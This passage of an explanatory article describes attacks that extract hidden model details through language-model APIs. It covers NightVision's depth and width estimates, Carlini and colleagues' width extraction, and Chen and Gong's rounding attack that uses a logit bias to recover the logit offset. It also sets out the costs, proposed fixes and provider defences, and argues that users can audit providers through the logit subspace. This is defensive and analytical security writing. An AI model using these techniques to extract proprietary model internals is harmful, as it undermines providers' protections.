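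This takes only about 10 million tokens, but the estimates are rough. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average error was about 53% for both depth and parameter count, which for a 32-block model would mean estimating about 15 or 49 blocks. For smaller models, errors often exceeded 100%. The Qwen 3.5 models followed a different relationship from the others, and a commercial provider's hardware and software could also change it.

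### NightVision's cost

Ellis and colleagues found that models with billions of parameters require more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens, and their largest tests used about 8 × 10¹¹. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost $20,000 to $80,000, and the estimate might still be off by 25%. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues paid $200 and $800 to find the exact widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo.

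To get within 30% of the true width, NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini and colleagues' method for APIs that return one log-probability and let users set a logit bias. The 2024 attack was even cheaper in practice, because Carlini and colleagues used their faster five-log-probability method on OpenAI's models.

NightVision would not work as described on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which return no log-probabilities and do not let users change the temperature. Response times alone could at best give the product of the width and the number of blocks. The GPT-6 models that can run without reasoning are more vulnerable because they return up to 20 log-probabilities per position rather than the one NightVision assumes.

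### Rounding reveals the shared offset

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities or, in exact arithmetic, the effect of any bias, so the attacks above recover logits only up to a shared offset. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) shows that rounding can reveal this offset to an observer who sees only which token the model chooses.

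Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits. Numbers would be 0.01 apart just below 10 and 0.1 apart just above it. The logits (9.5, 9.0) and (8.5, 8.0) give identical probabilities, but adding 0.7 to the first logit and 1.22 to the second in each pair distinguishes them. The first pair rounds to (10.2, 10.2), a tie, while the second becomes (9.20, 9.22).

| Logits | Exact sums | Rounded sums | Chosen token |
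|---|---|---|---|
| (9.5, 9.0) | (10.2, 10.22) | (10.2, 10.2) | First, if it wins ties |
| (8.5, 8.0) | (9.2, 9.22) | (9.20, 9.22) | Second |

The spacing between floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. Chen and Gong can recover two original logits exactly by testing where the rounding changes. This takes at most 52 queries if they know roughly how large the logits are. The attack took an average of about 119 calls per input for Qwen3-0.6B when they also had to search for the range. It succeeded on all 128 inputs with each of three widely used programs for running language models. Once one original logit is known, the others can be calculated from the relative logits.

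Chen and Gong used this to extend the recovery of the final projection, where centring normally removes each column's mean. Their target was a model with only 260,000 parameters, a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64. They recovered its full projection up to a change of basis, including the column means, with a relative error of at most 0.000004. This took 1.4 to 2.7 million generated tokens. Only about 2% of them were used to find the offset, and most were used to recover the relative logits in the usual way.

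The extra information is of limited use to a thief because the column means do not affect the probabilities. The means can matter when a user applies a repetition penalty, which discourages repeated words, because the penalty's effect can depend on the shared offset. The attack also needs a logit bias and stable logits. In one test, running the same input in batches of different sizes changed the last digits of the logits, so recovery gave different values. Chen and Gong ran all the experiments on their own servers and were preparing to notify the three programs' developers.

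Their proposed fix is to subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias. In the example, both pairs become (0, −0.5), so no later response can be used to tell them apart. Many programs already subtract the maximum to prevent overflow in the softmax, but this doesn't help if they do it after adding the bias. Chen and Gong compared responses for logits that differed only by a shared offset. The chosen token differed in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons with the original software, in the same number when the subtraction came after the bias, and in none when it came before.

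The fix had little effect on ordinary use. It changed none of the model's choices in 9,216 tests with random biases. When the biases gave two tokens nearly equal logits, it changed 369 of 3,168 choices, all of which had been ties caused by rounding. The fix hides only the offset, so attackers can still recover the relative logits.

### What the defences cost users

Removing the logit bias is the most effective simple defence. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, and NightVision does not provide one, since it only estimates the model's dimensions. But developers would lose a tool they use to keep answers within a required format, block unwanted words and imitate the effects of fine-tuning.

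Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses. The list is safe only if it is short or the API returns no log-probabilities. Otherwise an attacker could keep the top token as a reference, forbid the others they have already seen, and read the log-probabilities of the next few from each response. With a limit of 300 forbidden tokens, which was OpenAI's old limit on biased tokens, this would reveal only about 305 logits per prompt, far fewer than the width of a large model.

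A provider could instead limit the number of biased queries for each prompt, so that no one collects enough logits. But a limit based on the model's width would reveal the width. The provider would also have to track prompts across all accounts, which creates privacy risks. It could look for suspicious query patterns instead of setting a fixed limit, but Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can often evade this kind of detection. A provider can also add noise to the logits or fake a larger width.

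Withholding log-probabilities also affects ordinary developers who use them to judge a model's confidence. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini asked for another way to score confidence.

### The case for keeping access

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should keep these interfaces because customers can use them to check what they are paying for. Each model's logits lie in a different subspace. In one test, an output from a Pythia-70m training checkpoint fit that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. A customer who records outputs at different times can therefore learn what kind of change the provider has made.

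| What changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No update |
| The logits, but not their subspace | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the final projection alone |
| The subspace, by a low-rank amount | A LoRA update |
| The whole subspace | Full fine-tuning |

Finlayson and colleagues had no efficient test for the LoRA case. The same comparison could show that a company is selling access to an open model in breach of its licence, although the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly.

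They also consider the harm to providers small, because knowing a model's width does not let a competitor copy it or improve their own. They acknowledge that full outputs can help someone train an imitation or reconstruct a hidden prompt, but describe these as known threats that their method only makes more efficient. The gain in efficiency is large, however, with a 66-fold saving for babbage-002. Anyone who recovers the subspace can also publish it for others to use.

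Their argument is strongest for the width and the final projection, which have little value to a thief, and weaker for cheap access to unlimited full outputs. An auditor needs only a few thousand complete outputs to find the subspace, and one more to check each later output. A provider could give an outside auditor that much access without offering it to every customer. Customers of GPT-6 Astra cannot currently make these checks because they receive no log-probabilities.
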